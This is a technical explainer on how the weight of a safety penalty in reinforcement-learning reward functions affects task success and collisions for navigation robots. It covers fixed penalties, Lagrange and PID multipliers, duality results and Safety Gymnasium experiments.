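# How the weight of a safety term affects task success in reinforcement learning navigation policies

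## What a safety term is and how its effect is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise later scores. A safety term is a part of the reward function that lowers the score for harmful events such as collisions. The designer sets the term's weight, which in navigation affects how often the robot reaches its goal as well as how often it hits something. In some experiments, a moderate penalty raised both task success and safety, while a large one left the robot standing still or wandering. In others, every increase in the penalty reduced performance.

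A robot may have to cross a cluttered room to reach a marked spot. Its policy is the trained function that maps what it observes, such as camera images or distances to nearby objects, to its next action. The environment gives a reward at every step, typically a small one for progress towards the goal and a larger one on arrival. The return is the sum of these rewards over one attempt, or episode. Researchers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Contact with the furniture is recorded in a separate number, the cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated rooms of this kind. By default, its cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 for every other step. Some of its hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, so only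 the cost marks them as dangerous.

### Three ways to put safety into the objective

The simplest way is a fixed penalty. Write J_R for a policy's expected return and J_C for its expected cost. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

J_R − λJ_C

where λ, the safety weight, is a number that the designer picks before training and leaves alone. Suppose the robot in the room has three options. Driving straight through the clutter brings a return of 10 and a cost of 4. A detour along the wall takes longer, which lowers the return to 8, and brushes one chair, for a cost of 1. Standing still earns nothing and hits nothing. At λ = 0.5 the straight route wins by 8 points to 7.5. At λ = 1 the detour wins by 7 to 6. At λ = 10 the straight route scores −30 and the detour −2, so standing still, at 0, is the best the robot can do. The changeovers lie at λ = 2/3 and λ = 8.

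In a real task, nobody knows the changeovers beforehand. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot calculate which weight will produce the desired level of safety, and has to train a policy to see what a given weight does. A penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may stop the robot from learning anything.

They therefore recommend a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the designer sets a limit d on expected cost and training looks for the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d. With d = 2, the detour is the best of the robot's three options because the straight route exceeds the limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the simulator, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. A designer who uses a fixed penalty chooses the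 fine, whereas one who uses a constraint chooses the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier. It is again a λ in front of the cost, but training changes it as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how fast the weight moves, and the maximum with 0 keeps the weight from going negative, which would reward the robot for collisions. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used a starting λ of 1.0, η = 0.035 and several cost limits, including 25. If a policy with these settings has an average cost of 45 per episode, it is 20 over the limit, and the update gives λ = 1.0 + 0.035 × 20 = 1.7. If the heavier penalty then makes the policy more careful and its average cost drops to 15, which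 is 10 below the limit, the next update gives λ = 1.7 − 0.035 × 10 = 1.35.

After that second update the policy is well inside the limit, but its safety weight is higher than at the start because the multiplier adds up past violations and takes time to come back down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed the overshoots and oscillations in this kind of training to that accumulation, which makes the multiplier lag behind the cost as both rise and fall. A multiplier experiment therefore exposes the policy to a changing weight during training. If λ stayed constant, the method would reduce to the fixed penalty, because the quantity it maximises, J_R − λ(J_C − d), differs from J_R − λJ_C only by the constant λd.

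### Why λ = 1 has no common meaning

Published weights can't be pooled to find which values count as moderate, because the effect of a weight depends on the units of reward and cost. If every reward in the example is multiplied by 10, the robot faces the same room with the same three options, but the changeovers move from 2/3 and 8 to about 6.7 and 80. A weight of 1, which used to produce the detour, now produces the straight route. Stooke and colleagues state the general rule that scaling all rewards by a factor ρ leaves the best policy under a cost limit unchanged and multiplies the λ that yields it by ρ. The units of cost matter too. A robot that leans against a wall for 50 steps incurs a cost of 50 if the designer counts steps in contact and a cost of 1 if the designer counts collisions, so the same λ penalizes it fifty times as much in one study as in the other.

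Stooke and colleagues also propose a remedy. A learning algorithm updates a policy using gradients, the directions in which small changes to the policy raise the return or the cost fastest. They multiply the cost gradient by β, the length of the return gradient divided by that of the cost gradient, so that the two have equal length at λ = 1. When they scaled the rewards in one Safety Gym task by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three training runs differed greatly without the correction but nearly coincided with it.

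Spoor and colleagues adopted this correction, which gives λ = 1 the same meaning across their tasks but does not make their λ comparable with that of a study that leaves the gradients uncorrected. The effective weight on cost under the correction is λβ, and β changes as the policy learns, so the penalty drifts during training even when λ is fixed at 1. The shape of the curve and the ratio between two weights on it can still be compared across studies, as with a finding that success collapses at ten times the weight at which it peaks.

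### Counting successes and collisions

Training maximises return, but return is a poor measure of whether the robot completes its task. In Safety Gym, a new goal appears each time the robot reaches the last one until the episode's time runs out, so return reflects how many goals the robot reaches. Most navigation studies instead report a success rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the task. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual criterion for success, which is that the robot must signal that it has finished while within a set distance of the goal. The paper suggests a distance of twice the robot's width, or 40 cm for its 20 cm robot. In studies where robots follow spoken or written directions, the threshold is typically 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of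 Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

This definition does not cover collisions, and studies differ on whether to include them. In the real-world trials of *Narrate2Nav* (2025), success means reaching the goal, and the experimenters separately count how often a person has to give way to the robot. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), a trial fails if the safety operator has to take over because a collision is imminent. Under the second convention, a more careful policy can succeed more often without getting better at finding its way, so a rise in success with the safety weight would partly reflect how failures are counted.

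Collision rate has at least two meanings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot policies that work from images and language, defines it as collisions per time step, averaged over episodes. It uses a separate name, safety violation rate, for the share of episodes with at least one violation. The two measures can differ widely. If every step in contact counts as a collision, a robot that leans against a wall for 50 of 500 steps in one episode and has no collisions in nine others has a rate per step of 1% and a rate per episode of 10%. A robot that touches a chair for a single step in each of ten 100-step episodes also has a rate per step of 1%, but its rate per episode is 100%.

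A robot that does nothing scores well on either version. In one scene of *IndustryNav* (2025), a test of general-purpose vision-and-language models in simulated industrial sites, Gemini completed none of the four tasks but had a collision rate of only 1.77%, while Astra completed two with a collision rate of 0.96%. Four tasks are too few to rank the models, but they show that a low collision rate means little without the success rate.

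The safe success rate combines the two by measuring the share of all test episodes that the robot completes without any violation. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) call successes without contact "clean" and successes with contact "dirty". They tested six published policies in a simulator that let the robot slide along obstacles, and between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful episodes contained contact. They tested finished policies and did not vary a safety weight, so their results show how much contact a plain success rate can leave out, but not how a penalty would change the amount of contact.

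Success weighted by path length (SPL) accounts for detours as well as failures. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took. SPL is the average over episodes. If every episode succeeds but the robot always travels twice as far as necessary, its SPL is 0.5, the same as for a robot that takes perfect routes but succeeds half the time. Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the field's main measure and listed contacts with obstacles among the optional ones. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) argues that SPL rewards tight turns around obstacles and does not account for pauses. This makes SPL awkward for studying safety weights, because a robot lowers its score by keeping well clear of obstacles but not by stopping in front of them and then passing close by. Li and colleagues suggest that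 departures from the shortest path often indicate navigation failures with safety implications, but if a policy was trained to avoid collisions, a longer path may just as well result from the safety term.

In an invented example of how much the measures can differ, two policies attempt the same ten crossings, each with a shortest path of 10 m. The policy trained without a safety term takes the shortest path whenever it succeeds, and the one trained with a safety term travels 12.5 m.

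| Ten crossings | No safety term | With safety term |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, no contact | 3 | 5 |
| Goal reached, with contact | 5 | 1 |
| Goal missed, no contact | 0 | 3 |
| Goal missed, with contact | 2 | 1 |
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Collision rate, per episode | 70% | 20% |
| Safe success rate | 30% | 50% |
| SPL | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The success rate falls by 20 points and the safe success rate rises by 20. Both results correctly describe the same twenty runs, but a researcher who reports only one rate will conclude that safety hurts performance or helps it, depending on which one they choose.

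### Three curves, and what it takes to see them

Success plotted against λ could plausibly take three shapes. It may fall throughout, rise at first and then fall (a non-monotonic effect), or stay level over a wide range and then collapse. The robot with three options produces the last shape. The straight route and the detour both reach the goal, so success stays at 100% until λ passes 8 and then drops to zero, while return goes from 10 to 8 to 0. If training always found the best policy for each weight, return could never rise with λ, but success rate still could. A curve for one measure therefore should not be used in place of a curve for the other.

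To see which shape applies, an experimenter has to run a sweep, that is, to train separate policies at several weights with everything else held equal. An on/off comparison has only two points, one policy without the safety term and one with it at a single weight. These invented success rates show what gets lost:

| Shape | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling throughout | 80% | 74% | 60% | 35% |
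| Rising, then falling | 70% | 82% | 78% | 10% |
| Level, then collapsing | 80% | 80% | 79% | 5% |

Comparing a single weight with no safety term cannot reveal a peak, because identifying one requires an intermediate weight that does better than both a smaller and a larger one. In the second row, turning the term on at λ = 1 raises success by 8 points, but this result doesn't show that a lighter penalty would have done better or that a heavier one would have ruined the policy. Turning it on at λ = 10 lowers success by 60 points. Both results are sound, but if λ = 10 were the only weight tested, all three rows would suggest that safety terms are harmful.

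Most published comparisons nevertheless test the safety term only on or off, and the computing time needed to test many weights is a likely reason. Spoor and colleagues tested 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10 on eight simulated tasks, four of them navigation. They repeated each setting with ten seeds, a seed being one independent training run with its own random numbers. This took 2,000 training runs, at roughly 23 processor-core hours each. Return fell as λ grew on six of the eight tasks. On the other two it rose slightly over small stretches, which they think may come from smoothing noisy results. The smallest weight was 0.1 and no run used λ = 0, so the study could not have detected a gain from adding a very light penalty.

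## Why perfect training would never raise return

If training found the best possible policy for each weight, a larger λ could lower return or leave it unchanged, but could never raise it. The same is true of cost. This can be proved in a few lines of algebra, and it is consistent with the fall in return that Spoor and colleagues measured on most of their tasks. The proof is useful mainly for diagnosis, because if return or cost rises as λ increases in a real sweep, some condition of the proof has failed.

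### The proof

Take two weights, λ1 < λ2, neither of them negative. Let π1 be a policy that exactly maximises J_R − λ1J_C, and write R1 and C1 for its return and cost. Let π2 be a policy that exactly maximises J_R − λ2J_C, with return R2 and cost C2. At the smaller weight, π1 must score at least as well as π2:

(A) R1 − λ1C1 ≥ R2 − λ1C2

At the larger weight, π2 must score at least as well as π1:

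(B) R2 − λ2C2 ≥ R1 − λ2C1

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(λ2 − λ1)(C1 − C2) ≥ 0

The first bracket is positive, so C1 ≥ C2, which means the larger weight cannot raise cost. Rearranging (A) gives R1 − R2 ≥ λ1(C1 − C2). Neither factor on the right is negative, so R1 ≥ R2, and the larger weight cannot raise return.

Inequality (B) also limits how far return can fall. Together the two give

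λ1(C1 − C2) ≤ R1 − R2 ≤ λ2(C1 − C2)

so for each unit of cost that it avoids, the robot gives up between λ1 and λ2 of return. If cost stays the same, return has to stay the same too. A sweep in which return drops with no saving in cost is therefore as incompatible with perfect training as one in which return rises.

The argument assumes only that every policy has a return and a cost. Neither has to be a smooth function, and the argument doesn't depend on the robot or the learning algorithm. The operations-research paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* makes the same point about multipliers in general, which work for any real-valued objective over any set of choices. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved the result for long-run averages of reward and cost in systems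 with finitely many states.

### How success can rise while return falls

The proof does not involve success rate. In this invented example, a robot must get around a corner using one of three policies. The last three columns give each policy's score, J_R − λJ_C, at three values of the weight λ.

| Invented policy | Return | Contacts | Success rate | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
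|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 9.0 | 4 | 0.70 | 8.6 | 5.0 | −31.0 |
| Wide turn | 8.6 | 1 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 7.6 | −1.4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wide turn has 0.4 less return than the cut corner but 3 fewer contacts, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Waiting scores higher than the wide turn once λ exceeds 8.6. As λ grows, the return of the best-scoring policy falls from 9.0 to 8.6 to 0, as the proof requires, while success rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and then drops to 0. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that a large weight on safety can lead to this last outcome, a policy that is safe because it does not reach the goal.

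The policy that fails more often can earn the higher return when the task reward also counts speed. Suppose the reward function gives 4 for arriving and the rest for speed along the way. Cutting the corner then earns 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 for arrivals and 6.2 for speed, a total of 9.0, while the wide turn earns 3.4 and 5.2, a total of 8.6. If the designer doubles the arrival bonus to 8, the totals become 11.8 and 12.0. The wide turn is now the best policy even without a safety term, so adding one no longer raises success. If the reward is 1 for arriving and nothing else, without discounting, return equals the success rate, and the proof that a safety term cannot raise return applies to success too. How much a safety weight can raise success under perfect training therefore depends on how poorly the task reward measures success.

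### Four possible sources of a rise

The proof concerns the expected return of an exact maximiser in the environment where it trained. A published curve usually plots success instead of return, averages over a limited number of runs, and measures whatever policy the algorithm found, which may not be the best one. The policy is also often tested in an environment where it did not train. Without these four differences the curve could not rise, so every measured rise comes from at least one of them.

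Noise is the first explanation to check, because comparing policies in detail is pointless if the gap between them disappears on a rerun. The experimenter retrains with new seeds and tests on new episodes. If the rise was only noise, it shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate.

If success still rises, the next step is to compare success and return for the same policies, using the training environment and discounting. If success goes up while return goes down, the mismatch between the two measures is enough to explain the result, although training may still have missed the optimum. Raising the arrival bonus, as in the example, tests this explanation directly. Some of the rise in success may also come from counting collisions as failures.

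If adding a safety term raises the training return itself, this suggests that training without the term failed to find the best policy. Suppose that training without a safety term ends at a return of 7.5 and training at λ = 0.5 ends at 8.6, with both returns measured without the penalty. The second policy was available to the first run, so the first run missed its optimum by at least 1.1. If longer training without the penalty closes the gap, the penalty only made learning faster. If it doesn't, the experimenter can remove the penalty and continue training the policy from λ = 0.5. A return that stays at 8.6 or rises suggests that the penalty led training to a good policy that it didn't reach without the penalty.

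The size of the rise matters as well. Paternain and colleagues describe imperfect search by assuming that the penalised score of every trained policy lies within some amount β of the best possible score. Carrying β through inequalities (A) and (B) gives a limit on the rise:

R2 − R1 ≤ β(λ1 + λ2)/(λ2 − λ1)

Against a baseline with λ1 = 0, the gain in return is at most β. For two weights a factor of 1.2 apart, roughly the spacing that Spoor and colleagues used, it is at most 11β. A slight training error can therefore produce a small bump in return between neighbouring weights in a fine sweep. A large gain over a policy with no safety term, however, means that the baseline fell short of the best possible return by at least that much.

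Running the same policies in the training and test environments isolates the effect of test conditions. A policy that passes a table with 2 cm to spare may do well on the training floor but hit the table on a more slippery one, where a policy trained with a larger safety weight λ still has room. In that case, return falls as λ increases in the training environment but rises in the test environment. If the change of floor caused the whole rise, retraining all the policies on the slippery floor should remove it.

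These checks work for an on/off comparison as well as a sweep, because the proof needs only two weights. They can also support more than one explanation, as when a penalty speeds up learning and the resulting policy also performs better on a new floor.

### Recovering a constrained optimum through a multiplier

So far the designer has picked λ. In a CMDP the designer picks a cost limit d instead, and it is not obvious that any multiplier leads to the same solution. Write P* for the highest return among policies with J_C ≤ d, and for each λ ≥ 0 let

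D(λ) = the maximum over all policies of J_R − λ(J_C − d)

D(λ) is an upper bound on P* for every λ. The policy that attains P* has a cost no higher than d, so the term −λ(J_C − d) either adds to its return or leaves it unchanged. The duality gap is the difference between P* and the lowest of these upper bounds.

With a limit of 2 contacts, the wide turn is the best single policy of the three at the corner, with a return of 8.6. The lowest ceiling is about 8.73, at λ ≈ 0.13, which is 0.13 above that return. The gap closes if the robot may choose a policy at random for each episode. If it cuts the corner in one episode out of three and takes the wide turn in the other two, it averages exactly 2 contacts and a return of 8.73.

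*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning generally. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that a policy may be any random rule for choosing actions from states, and that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). It generalises the mixing of two routes. Each policy has an occupation measure, which records how often the robot is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this record. Any average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, so the best return, plotted against the cost limit, never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Fixed weights and cost limits therefore give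 the same set of best trade-offs.

A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary random rule. In their paper on safe policies, Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most (B + λ)ε/(1 − γ), where B bounds the reward per step, ε is the approximation error, γ is the discount factor and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With B = 1, λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, on a return that cannot exceed 100. This bound covers only what the network can represent, and they need the assumption about β to address whether training finds the right network.

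The theorem assumes that the world responds to the robot's actions according to one fixed set of probabilities, though the designer need not know them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The duality gap in this problem is above zero, and it falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

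### Why the theorem does not supply a weight

The multiplier that closes the gap is what economists call a shadow price, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines as the value of one additional unit of the constrained resource. At the corner, with a limit of 2 contacts, allowing 0.1 more contacts raises the best return by about 0.013, a shadow price of 0.13 per contact. Once the limit exceeds 4, the shadow price is zero because even the robot that cuts the corner stays within the limit.

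Calculating this multiplier requires knowing the best return for limits near d, which the designer hoped to learn by training. Paternain and colleagues remark that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem. The theorem guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists but gives no formula for it.

Knowing the multiplier may not be enough either. A policy that maximises the penalised score at some weight is always the best policy for a limit equal to its own cost, since a rival with a higher return and no more cost would have had a higher score. But the best policy for a given limit may not be the only maximiser at any weight. With a limit of 2 contacts, every weight below the changeover gives the cut corner, which has too many contacts, and every weight just above it gives the wide turn, which earns less return than the limit allows. At the changeover, both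 policies and all mixtures of them tie, so maximising the penalised score does not single out the one-in-three mixture. Beutler and Ross found the same structure in their setting, where the constrained optimum is either a single non-random policy or a mixture of two, equivalent to choosing between them by tossing a biased coin at every step.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the tie includes every policy. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them, where it cannot stay two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. If both regions' weights are below 1, the robot maximises the penalised return by spending half its time in the middle. If either weight exceeds 1,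 it does so by staying permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same.

This affects training with a Lagrange multiplier in practice. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard method of this kind on the example for 400,000 short episodes, the policy kept switching between extremes. It met the requirements on average over time, but no single policy along the way did. The policy also switched late. One multiplier passed 1 at about episode 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about episode 390,000. A researcher who stops such a run and tests the last policy may therefore get either extreme. To address this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the multiplier as an additional input and keep updating the multiplier while the robot operates.

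Even the exact multiplier may not give the most successes, because it is set to maximize return within a safety limit. At the corner, a limit of 2 contacts gives λ ≈ 0.13 and a mixture that succeeds 80% of the time. Any weight between that value and 8.6 gives the wide turn, which succeeds 85% of the time.

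## Safety Gymnasium: return falls as the weight grows

When Spoor and colleagues revised their study in March 2026, they knew of no earlier systematic measurement of how return and cost respond to λ. In their main experiment, a full sweep of fixed weights, return and cost both keep falling on most tasks as λ rises from its lowest value to its highest. This is close to what the proof predicts for perfect training.

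### The sweep

The eight tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the four navigation tasks, a simulated robot called Point turns and drives forwards or backwards on a flat floor. It has to reach a series of goals (PointGoal1), press the correct one of several buttons (PointButton1), push a box to a target (PointPush1) or drive round a circle that extends past the permitted area (PointCircle1). In the four velocity tasks, simulated robots called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forwards as fast as they can, and breaking a speed limit adds to the cost.

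Spoor and colleagues trained every policy for 35 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They spaced the 25 weights evenly on a logarithmic scale and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training.

The weights act through the gradient correction from the first section, in which the factor β scales the cost gradient to the length of the return gradient. With g_R and g_C for the gradients of return and cost, each update follows the direction

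(1 − u) g_R − uβ g_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ)

Here u divides the update between return and cost. At λ = 1 each gets half. At λ = 0.1 return gets 91% and cost 9%, and at λ = 10 the shares are reversed. Because the shares always add up to 1, a heavy penalty does not also make the updates larger. Larger updates could disrupt learning on their own.

Cost fell as λ grew on all eight tasks. Only PointPush1 and Hopper showed small increases in return, and results varied widely between seeds.

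Two of the four possible sources of a rise cannot apply here, because Spoor and colleagues plotted return instead of success and measured it in the environment where the policies trained. The other two, noise and imperfect training, remain possible. The gradient correction adds a third possibility, because β can differ between runs, so a run with a slightly larger λ may have had a lighter penalty. The bumps are small enough that any of these three could explain them.

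### The return-cost frontier

Each weight in the sweep produces one return and one cost, which Spoor and colleagues plot with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which no other policy has both a higher return and a lower cost. A designer who sets a cost limit of 25 wants the policy on the frontier at a cost of 25.

The slope of the frontier is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would bring. Where the slope is steep, tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of return, and Spoor and colleagues call the constraint restrictive. By the proof, the slope between two perfectly trained policies lies between their weights. Under the gradient correction, these weights are the effective weights, λβ.

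On PointCircle1 the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond it. Lowering the cost limit from 150 to 50 should therefore reduce return only a little, while lowering it from 20 to 10 should reduce return a lot. A moderate weight is worthwhile on such a task even though return never rises, because it removes most of the cost before the steep part begins. It has no such advantage on PointButton1, where the frontier has roughly the same slope throughout and each reduction in cost lowers return by about as much as the one before.

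Hopper's frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Return mostly keeps rising with cost, so Spoor and colleagues' description of the trade-off as non-monotonic fits only the slope. The best achievable returns cannot have this shape, because choosing at random between a policy with a cost of 200 and one with a cost of 400 would give a higher average return than the policies the sweep found near 300. Either PPO failed to find better policies in that range or smoothing distorted the curve.

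The slopes of the frontiers are only comparable within a task, since changing the units of reward is enough to make a frontier steeper. The velocity tasks have steeper frontiers than the navigation tasks, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the different scales of return and cost. They still conclude that the velocity constraints are more restrictive, which doesn't follow from the steeper slopes.

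The measured frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1, with 15 weights and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored past experience. The frontier had a different shape, and PPO gave the better trade-off. *SHAPO* (2026) describes a training method that favours policies whose performance changes little when their parameters shift slightly. The method achieved a better trade-off than the unmodified algorithm at every tested starting value of the Lagrange multiplier. A frontier from a sweep is therefore a lower bound on what a robot could achieve, because better training can raise return without allowing more cost.

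### Fixed, gradient-updated and PID-updated multipliers

Spoor and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the multiplier λ automatically during training works as well as a good fixed weight. They used cost limits of 10 and 25 for navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for velocity tasks. For each limit, they compared two ways of adjusting λ with the fixed weight at which the smoothed cost curve crossed that limit.

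One was the gradient update from the first section, which changes λ in proportion to the current excess over the limit. The other borrows proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method for keeping machines at a set point:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds at once and disappears when the excess does. The integral term keeps λ up after a long run of violations, and the derivative term raises it as soon as cost starts to climb. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to 0, which switches off the derivative term.

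On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, the return was 5.80 with the fixed weight, 6.62 with the gradient update and 22.34 with the PID update. But the PID policy got its high return by exceeding the limit, with a cost of 27.47. The step sizes may explain why it went so far over. By the published formulas, when cost is 20 over the limit, the gradient update adds 0.7 to λ, while the integral term of the PID update grows by only 0.002. Spoor and colleagues tested only this PID setting, which they list as a limitation.

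The velocity tasks show how much the ranking of the three methods depends on the limit, although they don't involve navigation. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 | 1,444; 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 428.9 | 1,683; 357.8 | 1,713; 347.5 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 | 3,128; 22.6 | 3,132; 29.8 |
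| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334; 410.2 | 3,400; 381.7 | 4,089; 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 | 2,746; 22.3 | 2,965; 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089; 283.8 | 2,940; 315.4 | 3,366; 387.0 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 | 3,387; 27.8 | 3,332; 18.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506.3 | 2,727; 323.5 | 2,204; 376.7 |

Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in four rows, the PID update in three and the fixed weight in one. With a limit of 25, the fixed weight was too cautious on every velocity task, where its average costs were between 0.5 and 6.3, and on PointCircle1, where its cost was 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing. A weight read off a curve could therefore miss the intended cost by a wide margin, even though each curve was based on 250 training runs.

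In the two Ant rows, return with the gradient update was higher under the tight limit (3,387) than under the loose one (2,727). Perfect training could not produce this result, because a policy that satisfies the tight limit also satisfies the loose one. The runs under the loose limit therefore missed at least 660 of the return available to them. Part of the gap may be chance, since the spread under the loose limit was large (±1,055), but the likely reason is that training fell short of the best policy.

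Older comparisons also suggest that tuning matters more than the type of update. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and gradient updates after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to goals, both updates had a mean task score of 2.91, and the mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the gradient update. Its PID settings, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, were far larger than those of Spoor and colleagues, though the units of λ may differ.

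A large integral term can also make a policy safer than the constraint requires. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), when training started from unsafe policies, the integral grew so quickly that λ became large and the policy became 100% safe. The proposed remedy limits this growth while violations are large. Neither of the two fixed penalties tested in the same experiments reached the required probability of safety, although one earned more reward than both the remedy and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

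### Earlier experiments among obstacles

Before the Safety Gymnasium sweep, Paternain and colleagues compared fixed weights with Lagrange multipliers in a simpler navigation task. A robot crosses a 10-by-10 square with five obstacles, and its reward at every step is minus the squared distance to the goal. Each obstacle has its own multiplier and its own constraint, which requires a safety level of 99.9%.

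After 40,000 training iterations, the smallest multiplier was 1.128, for a round obstacle in the middle that the robot could easily go around. The largest was 2.835, for a rectangle near the goal that forced a long detour. Paternain and colleagues then removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the policy. Removing the rectangle improved the reward most and removing the round obstacle improved it least, as expected if a multiplier measures how much a constraint lowers the reward.

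The researchers also trained policies with the same fixed weight on all five obstacles. At a weight of 1.128, the policy missed the required safety level even on average over 500 test runs. At 2.835, it was safe but earned less reward than the policy with separate multipliers, because every obstacle carried the penalty suited to the most difficult one. The two weights differ by a factor of only 2.5, so the range between too little safety and too much caution was narrow, although the researchers tested only these two settings.

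In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) trained policies with fixed weights from 0.5 to 14 in a similar square with five round obstacles. Here λ multiplies the probability that the robot stays clear of every obstacle for the whole episode. In tests of 1,000 episodes per policy, larger weights made more episodes safe but lowered the reward. This safety term is hard to learn from because its gradient estimate is zero after any episode that contains a violation. Some weights needed up to two million training episodes.

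*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023), a follow-up study, compared this per-episode term with the more common kind, which counts safe steps. The fixed weights ran from 10 to 50 for the per-episode term and from 40 to 250 for the per-step term. With either term, safer policies had lower returns, but at the same level of safety the per-episode term gave higher returns overall. The result was similar in a second task with one large obstacle, longer episodes and a simpler policy, where the weights went up to 1,500 for the per-episode term and 3,000 for the per-step term.

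The per-step term is at a disadvantage because a single bad step makes a whole episode unsafe. With 21 recorded steps per episode, a policy that is unsafe in 5% of episodes may be unsafe in as few as 0.05/21, or 0.24%, of its steps. To guarantee that 95% of episodes are safe, a per-step constraint must therefore require 99.76% of steps to be safe. This excludes policies that meet the 95% requirement but spend several steps inside an obstacle whenever they fail. The choice of safety term, and not only its weight, can therefore affect how much return a policy loses to reach a given level of safety.

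None of the results above is a success rate. All three studies based the reward at every step on distance from the goal, so a detour lowers the return even if the robot arrives safely.

### Weights below 0.1 and the success rate

The smallest weight in the Safety Gymnasium sweep was 0.1, so the sweep would have missed a peak in return at any lower weight. At 0.1, the cost gradient already has a tenth of the influence of the return gradient.

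Some studies include training without a safety term. Chen and colleagues tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions, with and without a Lagrange multiplier on two Safety Gym tasks. They used ten training runs per method.

| Task | Return without multiplier | Return with multiplier | Safety without | Safety with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 14.79 | 5.63 | 80.6% | 89.4% |
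| CarGoal1 | 17.65 | 7.85 | 79.9% | 89.4% |

In both tasks, the multiplier cut return by more than half and raised safety by about nine points. The paper's own per-episode method kept more of the return on CarGoal1, scoring 14.62 with 99.1% safety, but its return was still lower than that of DDPG without a constraint. This comparison of training with and without a constraint did not include a small fixed penalty.

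*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weight of zero with eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000. The study applied these multipliers to trained models that adapt to a new task by using a record of their earlier attempts, without further training. On CarGoal, return at every tested multiplier was below 75% of its value at a weight of zero. This comparison also leaves out very light penalties, since the smallest multiplier was 0.3.

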